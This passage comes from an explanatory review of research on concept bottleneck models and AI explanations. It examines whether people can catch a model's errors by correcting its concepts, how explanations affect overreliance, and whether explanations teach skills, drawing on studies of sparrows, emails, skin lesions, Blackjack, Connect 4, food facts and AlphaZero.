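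### Correct concepts with a wrong label

How often this happens depends on the task. Bogani and colleagues built two CBMs with six concepts each, one for phishing emails and one for their two sparrow species. The email model labelled 92.3% of its test emails correctly. When the researchers gave its label predictor the dataset's concept labels instead of the encoder's predictions, accuracy rose only to 93%, so correcting every concept would have removed only a small share of the errors. The other errors arise because the six concepts don't contain enough information. A fraudster can write a calm, businesslike message with no warning, deadline or attachment, and a reader who checks for these features will find the model's list correct.

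For the sparrow model, the same replacement raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. This result follows from how the data were set up. The concept labels in CUB were the same for every bird of a species, and the researchers chose six concepts on which the two species differ, so a full set of true values identifies the species. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that correcting concepts corrects the label.

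Even the sparrow model could in principle return a wrong label with every concept shown correctly, because participants saw each concept as a blue box (detected) or a grey one (not detected) while the label predictor used a strength between −1 and 1. Suppose, with invented weights, that the score for a Savannah Sparrow is

2 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 2 × warm-coloured eyebrow

and that a negative score means the other species, Le Conte's Sparrow. A Savannah Sparrow in a photo has all three marks, and the encoder detects them with strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. All three boxes are blue, as they should be, but the score is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the label is wrong. At full strength the score would be 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the label would be right. The user has no way to supply the missing strength. Clicking a blue box sets the concept to −1, and clicking again restores the original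 0.3. Bogani and colleagues did warn participants that the same boxes could come with different labels.

A list can also omit something the label depends on. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) created an artificial task with a known rule. The model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types by body parts such as the head and feet. In one version, the concept list names only six of ten foot shapes, as it might if annotators had worked from a small sample. In the test, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes. For these robots, every foot concept is correctly marked "absent", so the list can't show what their feet look like. With all concepts set to their true values, the CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with listed foot shapes but only 77% of those with unlisted ones.

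A complete list of concepts isn't enough if the label predictor uses it badly. In another of their tasks, a model checks finished Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A single broken rule makes a grid invalid, so the 27 answers determine whether it is valid. The model passes a grid to a person when its confidence is low. Three of the four CBM designs still had low confidence on 38% to 49% of these grids after a simulated person had verified all 27 concepts, because they had not learned firmly enough that one violation makes a grid invalid.

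The opposite mismatch, a correct label with a wrong concept, may lead people to reject a good answer. Bogani and colleagues looked for this among the sparrow photos their model labelled correctly. Each wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 for participants who could see the concepts but not change them, and by 1.21 for those who could change them. The two trends differed (p = 0.042), but neither was reliable by itself, and no photo had more than two wrong concepts. One possible reason for the difference is that a user who corrects a wrong concept and sees the label stay the same learns that the mistake didn't affect it.

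### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people can use these checks. In one, 363 people sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but the concepts, such as "operational tone", were partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people sorted photos of the two sparrows, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see. The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. They also used only sparrow photos that showed all the relevant parts of the bird.

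In both studies, the model labelled eight of each participant's ten items correctly. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label alone, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could change. They warned everyone with AI support that the system could make mistakes, and offered a bonus to the five most accurate people in each condition.

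In the email study, accuracy was 76% without support, 81% with the label alone and 83% in both conditions with concepts. All three kinds of support were reliably better than none, but they did not differ reliably from one another. The sparrow results were similar overall:

| Sparrow study | All photos | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
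| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| The same, without people who never changed a concept | 86% | 91% | 65% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the other two columns and the model's accuracy, which was eight photos in ten. Those columns are rounded, so each approximate figure could be off by four or five points.

Only support that included concepts made participants reliably more accurate than no support. Accuracy with concepts differed reliably from accuracy with labels alone only after the researchers excluded participants who never changed a concept.

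The last column of the table, which covers photos the model got wrong, is the most relevant to finding wrong outputs. There were only two possible answers, so participants who were wrong on these photos gave the same answer as the model. People without support did so about 31% of the time, through their own mistakes. People shown only the model's label did so about 45% of the time, and adding concepts they could not change did not visibly reduce that rate. These differences were not statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, but their direction suggests that people relied too much on the model.

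In the email study, participants who saw the concepts were right on 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, against 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the only comparison in either study where concepts reliably helped people resist the model's errors, even though this task had the vaguer concepts and participants in this condition couldn't change them. People without support did about as well on these emails, so the concepts seem to have undone the harm of a wrong label without making people better at spotting fraud. Participants may have compared a concept such as "problem alert" with the text and judged for themselves, which doesn't require the model to recalculate anything.

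Concepts seem to have been easier to judge than labels for the sparrows, but probably not for the emails. Two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the study's items, using the definitions given to participants. They agreed on 90% of the judgements for sparrows but only 74% for emails. Unaided participants classified 73% of the sparrows and 76% of the emails correctly. The comparison is imperfect because agreement between two researchers is not the same measure as accuracy among the public.

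The boxes also did not always name what the encoder had learned to detect. To make the concepts easier to understand, the researchers renamed "brown crown" to "crested head" and a concept about the nape to "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who looked for a crest was therefore checking a property that the encoder had not been trained on. If the participant disagreed with the box, the encoder could have made an error, or the new name could describe something different from the original.

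### The people who did not check

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one. Including those who never made a change, participants changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of right ones in the sparrow study, and 22% and 9% in the email study. Participants in both studies therefore left most of the wrong concepts unchanged.

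When Bogani and colleagues excluded the sparrow participants who never changed a concept, accuracy in this condition rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% with label-only support (p = 0.049). On the reported figures, about 60% of this gain came from photos the model had labelled correctly, though rounding means the share could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Bogani and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to photos the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, compared with a rise from 89% to 91% where it was right. But the model was right on 80% of the photos, so the 2-point rise there added 1.6 points to overall accuracy, while the 5-point rise on the other 20% added 1.0.

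The advantage over label-only support splits in a similar way. Accuracy was six points higher where the model was right, which contributes 4.8 points to the overall advantage, and about ten points higher where it was wrong, which contributes 2.0. In the researchers' own tests, after the exclusion, the advantage was reliable for photos the model got right (p = 0.031) but not for those it got wrong. Much of the benefit therefore came from people keeping correct labels they would otherwise have overruled, which is useful in a decision aid but different from finding a wrong output.

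The exclusion also means comparing people who chose to use a feature, who may have been more motivated, with a group that includes every kind of participant. Judging by the rounded figures, the sparrow participants who never changed a concept scored about 78%, while people who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them scored 82%. Ignoring a button should not lower someone's score, so part of this gap probably reflects who ignored it, although with 30 people it could also be chance.

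Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that excluding participants who never clicked brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their detailed results weaken this reply. Compared with no support, changeable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.65 in the email study, and by 2.04 after the exclusion. For sparrows, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69. The increase was smaller for emails, but an increase in both studies is what one would expect if more careful people were more likely to click.

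Comparing the same people's answers on different photos gives better evidence. Participants in the sparrow study were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they had not, and the difference remained when the analysis included only people who had clicked at least once. General motivation can't explain it, but the choice of photo could, because people may have changed concepts where the bird was clearly visible and the error obvious. In the email study, where correcting concepts rarely fixed a wrong label, accuracy was 82% with a change and 83% without.

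People who used the boxes rated the model slightly lower on one of eight trust questions, about whether it could do better than a novice. For sparrows, their median rating was 4 out of 7, compared with 5 among people who saw only the label. The lower rating isn't necessarily a problem, because the model is wrong one time in five. Participants who could change concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without support.

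The sparrow study lost many more participants than the email study. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 failures, 130 were in the condition without support and only nine were in the one with changeable concepts. The remaining unsupported participants may have been unusually attentive, which would make the measured benefit of support too small. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning participants completely at random after the first 400 people, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

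### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also let people change a CBM's concepts, but with sliders instead of on-off boxes. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin photos as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten photos. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

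Seven of the twelve participants moved a slider at least once. Participants chose the model's label in 81.8% of the cases where they moved no sliders, well above the model's accuracy of 70%, but agreed with its initial label in only 65.6% of the cases where they moved one. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But the disagreement could equally have led to the interventions, since a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to move sliders. Agreeing with about 70% of the labels also shows good judgement only if those labels are the correct ones.

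The accuracy measure avoids this problem and shows no benefit from intervening. Participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With twelve participants, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The model looked at a picture of the cards, predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it followed a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not matter. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate. The other was 81.3% accurate because the researchers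 had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. For each version, one group saw only the recommended move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also adjust them, and a fourth had heatmaps as well.

Players who saw the concepts were more accurate than those who did not, scoring 91.0% against 84.6% with the accurate model and 81.4% against 78.1% with the inaccurate one. Over both models, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). Letting players change the concepts as well did not significantly improve accuracy further. Of the 52 players who had sliders for changing the concepts, 23 used them. With the inaccurate model and no heatmaps, players who used the sliders scored 84.3%, against 75.7% for those who did not. With the accurate model, they scored 83.8% against 86.6%. This pattern would make sense if sliders help only when there are errors to correct,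 but each of the eight groups had just 13 people. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

Players chose a move that the model had recommended in 86.7% of cases where they intervened and 77.1% of cases where they did not. Furby and colleagues use agreement as a measure of trust, and they warn that trust can turn into overreliance because accuracy did not rise with agreement. The increase may have another cause. A move counted as agreement if it matched the model's recommendation either before or after the player's changes, so players who intervened had more than one chance to match. They could also have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already preferred, in which case the increase would reflect players changing the recommendation to fit their own view.

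Players' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how useful they were. On a questionnaire about explanation quality, scored from 0 to 1, players who saw the accurate model's recommendations without any explanation gave an average score of 0.74, close to the average of 0.75 for all players.

### Corrections by a simulation and by people

The belief that corrections improve a CBM comes largely from simulations. Koh and colleagues, for example, replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset. Such simulations don't account for users who may choose the wrong value, give up or click out of curiosity.

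Skirzyński and colleagues measured what happens when the corrector makes mistakes. In their robot task, they compared corrections from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who was right about every concept 80% of the time, and a language model that looked at the picture. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall. Before any corrections, a CBM with exactly the concepts that determine the robot's type was 84.5% accurate, and an ordinary network without concepts was 88% accurate.

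| Who corrects | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The CBM is clearly better than the ordinary network when the perfect corrector checks its concepts. When the expert checks them, the CBM barely matches the ordinary network after one correction and falls behind as the expert checks more concepts. This is probably because the first correction is made to the concept most likely to change the label, while later ones often replace values that were already right. An expert who is wrong about one concept in five will make some of those values wrong.

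The expert's and the language model's corrections differed in how much they helped because the two made mistakes on different concepts. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees. The CBM's encoder also had trouble with knees, so that concept needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the benefits swapped too. The usefulness of a person's corrections therefore depends on their accuracy on the concepts the model often gets wrong, not just their average accuracy. In real photos, people may find those concepts hard too, such as when a mark is in shadow.

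A developer's seemingly harmless choice can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The researchers prevented the CBM from using knees as evidence, which a developer might do because both types of robot have them. This improved accuracy before corrections, because the unreliable knee concept could no longer cause errors. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, while the unrestricted model gained about eight and ended up more accurate.

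In other versions of the task, a vision-language model labelled the concepts for training, or automated methods chose the concepts. Replacing the CBM's predicted concepts with their true labels then made it less accurate. For one set of concepts, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. It fell by a similar amount when the researchers only rounded the predictions to "present" or "absent", which is a sign of leakage. A user could therefore correct every concept accurately and end up with a less reliable label.

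Furby and colleagues drew the same kind of curve using the changes people actually made. The concept values mostly became more accurate, but the model's labels usually did not. Label accuracy improved or stayed the same only for the inaccurate Blackjack model. The researchers suspect that CBMs weight different concepts from those people consider important, so people correct concepts that hardly affect the label. In the dermatology study, only 14 of 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis.

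Another reason is that many of these interventions were not corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes in the Blackjack study as adjustments, such as moving a slider to an intermediate value or changing the same concept repeatedly, and players moved 60 back close to their starting values. If a player sets the dealer's card to a different value to see what the model would recommend, its recommendation will naturally be wrong for the cards on the table. Over time, players made fewer changes to concepts that were already right but kept changing the wrong ones at about the same rate, which suggests that they explored first and corrected later.

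The sparrow study shows roughly how far real users are from simulated ones. Participants who clicked at least once acted on about half of the wrong concepts and 8% of the right ones. A perfect corrector would change all the wrong concepts and none of the right ones, while the simulated expert, if asked about every concept, would correct 80% of the wrong ones but spoil 20% of the right ones. Real users were more cautious than either, which limits both how many errors they can fix and how many they can introduce.

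When a model describes a user's own interests, the user's corrections are right almost by definition. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender that described each user's interests as a set of editable concepts. When users edited the concepts, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. A beginner correcting a model's description of a sparrow's eyebrow, however, may be less reliable than the model.

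### Wrong explanations and overreliance

All these checks assume that people notice when an explanation is wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imperfections of XAI*. Each of the 136 participants identified 12 birds from photos, first alone and then with an AI's label and explanation. The label and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and all four combinations appeared equally often.

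Some participants read a sentence about the bird's features, which is close to a list of concepts in prose. Others saw three photos that the AI treated as similar. An explanation counted as right if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong about the species. For example, one wrong sentence described a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head, which the species does not have. A wrong set of photos showed at least two birds of other species. A quiz at the start divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

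To measure whether people relied on the AI correctly, the researchers looked at how often people changed a wrong first answer to the right one when the AI was right, and how often they kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. Both measures are needed because someone who always copies the AI scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

When the AI was right, a wrong explanation made people less likely to adopt its answer. The drop was largest for photos, where non-experts switched to the right label 26 percentage points less often when the three photos were wrong than when they were right. With sentences, the difference was only three points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong sentences misled non-experts less. But non-experts may have followed the label because they couldn't tell a wrong sentence from a right one or didn't use the sentence at all. In that case, the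 sentences would have been useless for catching errors. The paper is also inconsistent about non-experts, since the researchers report in their discussion of another analysis that non-experts switched correctly more often after wrong explanations than after right ones.

The results for experts show more clearly how an explanation can cause overreliance. When the AI named the wrong species, experts who had been right at first kept their answer 57% of the time if the three photos did not fit that species, but only 29% of the time if the photos did fit, probably because matching photos made the wrong answer more plausible. The inconsistent photos worked as a warning, although they were the worse explanation by the researchers' definition. The pattern was slightly reversed with sentences, with experts keeping their right answers nine percentage points more often when the sentence correctly described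 the wrong species.

Of these cases, the sentence about the wrong species is the most similar to a concept list. "This bird has a yellow breast and a black throat" may accurately describe the named species but not the bird in the photo. The sentence would then match a field guide, so a reader could find the error only by comparing it with the photo and noticing that the throat isn't black.

Other evidence on overreliance is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite a study in which feature-based explanations led people to rely too much on an AI, while examples improved their decisions. That result is hard to reconcile with how the experts in their own study responded to matching photos. In the 2024 melanoma study, the small rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically reliable.

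Spitzer and colleagues also examined whether people who prefer pictures respond differently from people who prefer words. Participants with a stronger preference for visual information were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own answer when the AI was wrong. It would explain both results if these participants were more willing to accept the AI's answer, however they interpreted the explanation.

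## What people can do once the explanation is gone

In the studies of emails, sparrows and skin lesions, people could see the model's answer while they decided, so their scores don't show what they could do alone afterwards. Learning is an improvement in a person's performance that remains when the AI and its explanation are gone. Most of the Merlin users in the interview study hoped for this improvement, and only an unaided test can show whether explanations provide it.

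### What a test of learning needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners identify 55% of wrens unaided, 80% with a model's label and explanation on the screen, and 65% once both are gone. The rise from 55% to 80% doesn't show learning, because beginners could achieve it by copying the labels of a model that is right 80% of the time. The rise from 55% to 65% remains without the model's help, but practice alone might have produced it. If another group saw the same photos with the correct names and no explanations, and went from 55% to 63%, the explanations added only two points.

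A learning test therefore needs a pre-test, a comparison group that gets labels or feedback without explanations, and an unaided post-test. The post-test should use new photos, because a person can remember that a particular photo showed a House Wren without being able to recognise another House Wren. It should also come after a delay, ideally of days or weeks, because people forget much of what they can repeat a minute after learning it.

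*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) describes a design that meets most of these requirements. The study measured how well people played an unfamiliar game before and after training. During training, everyone chose between moves and then saw how each move was labelled, but only one group also saw explanations in words and pictures. Any difference in improvement between the groups should therefore come from the explanations.

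By contrast, Bogani and colleagues withheld feedback partly to limit learning, so their sparrow results are not evidence that people can't learn from concepts.

### Learning from highlighted regions

Several experiments have tested whether people learn to tell similar things apart when a computer highlights the important part of an image without naming any concepts. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) used heatmaps computed from a trained network because they found that the named attributes in existing datasets, such as "forehead color", were often too coarse for teaching very similar categories. On their butterfly photos, the heatmaps highlighted the band on a Viceroy's wing and the white spots on a Queen's, which people commonly use to identify these species.

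They taught online workers to recognise five butterfly species, three conditions of the retina in eye scans, or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each worker labelled 20 training images and received feedback after each one. Some workers saw only the correct label, while for others the heatmap also flashed on and off over the image. Everyone then labelled 20 test images without help or feedback. About 40 people took part for each combination of dataset and training method, and these were their average scores on the test:

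| Training | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, labels and heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Selected images, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Selected images, labels and heatmaps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

Guessing would score 20% on the butterflies and 33% on the eye scans and the characters. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the heatmaps. The heatmaps added about two points for the butterflies and nearly 12 for the other two. The eye scans are all aligned the same way and have little distracting background, which made it easier to produce clear heatmaps. Mac Aodha and colleagues describe no pre-test, but they assigned people to the methods at random, so the groups probably didn't differ much in what they already knew.

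In the last two rows, an algorithm selected the training images. It models the learner as someone who keeps a guess about the rule until it gives a wrong answer, then switches to another. The algorithm picks the images that should rule out the most bad guesses. In the version with heatmaps, it also gives priority to typical images and those whose heatmap is concentrated in a small area. The two versions therefore chose different images, so the difference between these rows doesn't measure the effect of the heatmaps alone.

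For the Chinese characters, people did worse with this selection. The fourth training image showed the same character as the third in very different handwriting, and most people got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues think this early confusion may have affected how people judged that character for the rest of the experiment. They then rebuilt the selection using people's judgements of which characters looked alike and manual ratings of the heatmaps. Average scores with heatmaps rose to 65.4%, the best result for the characters. People shown heatmaps therefore had both the worst and the best average scores, depending on which examples they saw.

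### Showing what separates two species

A heatmap for one species can highlight features that a similar species shares. Counterfactual explanations address this by showing what would have to change for the model to give a different label. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with two photos that the model assigns to different species. The model turns each photo into a grid of 49 cells. The method tries replacing each cell of the first photo with each cell of the second, a total of 2,401 possible swaps, and keeps the one that most increases the score for the second species. It repeats this until the label changes, which took 5.3 swaps on average for similar species. The explanation marks the best swap as a region in each photo, so a learner might see one bird's beak marked beside the other's.

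Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning used these explanations to learn pairs of bird species. Each session covered one pair, with nine training photos followed by five test photos. The species were called Alpha and Bravo so nobody could use their names as a clue. After a wrong answer in training, participants saw the marked regions, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or only a message that they were wrong. In the test, they classified the birds from memory.

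Average test accuracy was 78.8% with the counterfactual regions, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% without explanations. The advantage over no explanations reached a confidence level of only 87%, below the usual 95%, and the advantage over heatmaps reached only 51%. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the regions and 61.7% without explanations. The results are encouraging, but the study is too small to show that the regions improved learning.

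Poorly matched regions may also have limited the benefit. At least about three-quarters of the regions were near a recognisable part of the bird, but the two regions in a pair showed the same part only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. This swap may well affect the model's label, but it doesn't show a learner how the two birds' heads differ. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) developed a method that favours matching parts and tested it by teaching people bird species, with randomly generated explanations as one comparison. It concluded that matching parts matters for teaching.

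*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) changed both the explanations and the experiment. Its method scores each place in a photo by multiplying three quantities: the evidence for species A, the lack of evidence for species B, and the contribution to the classifier's confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers between 0 and 1, that a bird's throat rates 0.9 as evidence for A, 0.2 as evidence for B and 0.9 for confidence. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.65. A wing that rates 0.9 as evidence for both species, and also 0.9 for confidence, scores only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.08, so the explanation highlights the throat.

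Learners tried to tell Hooded Warblers from Kentucky Warblers, which can't be distinguished by colour alone. They took a pre-test of 20 photos, studied explanations for ten pairs of birds and then answered 20 questions. During training, the photos were dark except for the highlighted regions, so learners couldn't pick up other differences. Accuracy after training was 95% with the real regions, 60% with random regions and 77% with the whole photo lit.

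The comparison with the whole photo is the most useful, because learners in that group could see everything and still scored 18 points lower. Random regions hid most of the bird, so that group's low score could reflect missing information as much as bad guidance. Everyone answered "Don't know" to every question on the pre-test, which shows that they didn't know the two species but not how well they would have done by guessing. Guessing would score about 50% on the post-test, which had two possible answers. Wang and Vasconcelos don't report in their account of the experiment how many people took part, so it is hard to tell how reliable the large difference is.

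### Named concepts in two games

The strongest test of named concepts, *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), used games. It explained an expert AI player's moves to beginners in terms of what the moves achieve. The beginners played either Connect 4, where two people take turns dropping tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, or Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. A typical Connect 4 explanation is that the learner should play a column because this helps control the centre and makes three in a row. The concepts have no weights, and a separate model chooses them by matching the state of the game to a fixed set of explanations. They describe how a move helps in the game, which may not be how the AI selected it.

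Das and colleagues compared five groups of 15 people learning Connect 4. Participants played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play, and then played three more scored games without help. They didn't know the expert was an AI. One group watched the expert without any explanation. Another read which move the expert would make, and a third also read numbers comparing that move's value with those of the other moves. The last two groups read concept explanations, which the model chose for one group and fixed rules written by experts chose for the other.

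| What people saw with the expert's moves | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | −0.04 |
| The move in words | −0.04 |
| The move and the value of each option | −0.10 |
| Concepts chosen by expert rules | +0.26 |
| Concepts chosen by the model | +0.22 |

The group with concepts chosen by the model improved reliably more than each of the three groups without concepts. The study had a pre-test and suitable comparison groups, and the final games were new, so it is good evidence of short-term learning. The difference of about 0.25 between the model's concepts and no explanation is large, roughly 1.2 times the typical spread of scores within a group. But with 15 people per group the estimate is imprecise, and the real effect could be much smaller.

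Another problem with the score is that it is the average number of points per move under the reward scheme used to train the AI, not the share of games won. The scheme rewards the same concepts that appear in the explanations: making three in a row or taking the centre earns one point, blocking an opponent's win earns five, and winning earns ten. In a game of ten moves, taking the centre twice more would raise the score by 0.2, nearly the whole gain, even if the person still lost. The result shows that people began to apply the concepts they had read about, but it doesn't show by itself that they won more often.

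In Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues compared seven groups of 15 people. Scores changed by −0.04 in the group that read the full concept explanations, about the same as in the group with no explanation (−0.05). Only the group that read shortened explanations, which left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated instructions, did reliably better than the group with no explanation. Its score improved by 0.16. Here too, people score higher for doing things the explanations mention, such as reducing speed and tilt.

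People were poor judges of whether they had learned. In both games, participants in every group mostly agreed that they had improved, including those who had seen no explanations and whose average score had not gone up. Participants also rated every type of explanation as highly useful for understanding the game, so all of them would have seemed to work if judged by opinions alone.

### Learning from advice about food

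In the experiments on images and games, people knew they were there to learn or practise. Most people who use an AI just want to finish a task, and any learning happens along the way. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) call this incidental learning in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, where they measured it with questions about food.

In each question, participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. The answer depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each participant answered 24 questions in mixed order, three for each of eight facts. Of the three, one was a pre-test, one came with some form of help, and one was an unaided post-test with different meals.

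The explanation was a sentence stating the relevant fact. Like a concept, it named a property that a person can understand, but it included no weights or predicted concept values. The advice didn't come from a real model either. The researchers wrote it themselves, attributed it to a "Meal Assistant", and made it right every time, although they told participants that it could be wrong.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who goes from 50% correct to 75% has made half of the possible improvement and gets 0.5. If the score falls, the measure divides the loss by the starting score instead, so a fall from 50% to 25% gives −0.5. They calculated the benefit during the task the same way, using the questions that came with help.

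Each person answers only two or three questions per condition, because the eight facts are divided among three conditions, so individual scores are very rough. The average score can also be above zero even when nobody learns. For example, a person with two facts per condition and a constant 70% chance of answering correctly would score about 0.08 on average. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the scores.

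Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 participants, each compared one form of AI support with two conditions without AI. In one of these conditions, people learned only whether they had answered correctly, and in the other they also read the explanation after answering. Everyone went through all three conditions, with different facts in each.

| Form of AI support | Benefit during the task | Learning with the AI | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
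|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then the same support | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommended answer | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of support reliably helped people during the task more than the comparison conditions did. But when the AI recommended an answer and explained it, people learned no more than from a plain "correct" or "not quite", even though the explanation contained the fact they needed. When the AI gave only the explanation, people learned about as much as from feedback with an explanation, even though they never found out whether their answer was right. This is the clearest evidence that helping people with a task is different from teaching them.

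Gajos and Mamykina think that people process an explanation more carefully when they have to work out the answer from it. A person who reads "choose the salad" can choose it without thinking about avocados. They took the idea partly from a study of navigation aids. In that study, people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but they learned more about the route without the arrows.

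It is more surprising that people learned so little when they answered first. Earlier research had found that answering first reduces overreliance, and Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to encourage learning too. They suggest that people may have relied more on what they already knew and not combined it with the new information. If so, a design that helps people reject a model's errors does not necessarily help them learn.

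The three forms of support were never compared within the same experiment, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the groups of participants. Most people in the first two experiments were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. That difference probably doesn't account for the contrast, because a replication of the third experiment with only volunteers gave the same pattern. The paper gives the replication's size as both 270 and 300. The screen also differed slightly. When the explanation appeared alone, green arrows pointed to it, which may have drawn more attention to it. In the other forms of AI support, the arrows pointed to the recommended answer.

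People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation without a recommended answer than people who enjoy it less (an average of 0.39 versus 0.26). The two groups didn't differ reliably in the comparison conditions. Taking away the recommended answer may therefore help some learners more than others.

The median participant in the first experiment finished in six minutes, so the post-test measured what people remembered over a few questions, not over a week. A longer test could reduce or increase the differences.

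A concept bottleneck model could use the most successful arrangement by showing its concepts and hiding its label. A birder would see "white eyebrow: present" and have to work out the species. But it is obvious how to use nutritional facts, while a beginner who doesn't know which wren has a white eyebrow could do little with the concept alone. The food experiments also don't show what happens when the explanation is wrong.

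### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

A list of field marks teaches beginners what experts already know, but an AI might also teach experts something new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

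Schut and colleagues use "concept" in a broader sense, for a useful and compact piece of knowledge that one player can pass on to another. Their concepts have no names at first. Each is a direction in the network's activations, as in TCAV, but no person chose examples to define it. They started with positions in which a version of AlphaZero and a somewhat stronger version preferred different moves. A disagreement suggests that the stronger version had learned something late in its training.

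AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that it preferred with continuations that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. If the preferred continuation has the activations (3, 1) and the rejected one has (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 1, so it separates them using only the first activation. The real layer has 16,384 activations, and the method looks for the vector with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. When AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

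The researchers checked the method on ideas that already have names. For a set of strategic themes, the vectors ranked new positions correctly about 92% of the time. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along one of these vectors could also improve its performance on puzzles about the same theme, which suggests that the vectors affect its choice of moves rather than only correlating with it.

Most of the vectors found this way were of no use for teaching, because they applied to only one position or another model couldn't learn them. To filter them, Schut and colleagues trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the full version's moves on example positions for each concept. They then tested it on other positions that showed the same concept and compared its results with those of a copy trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

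Next, they removed concepts that seemed too close to human play. They compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in games between strong human players, to see which set better reconstructed each concept's vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. This is indirect evidence of novelty, since an idea can be rare in a sample of human games and still be familiar to some players.

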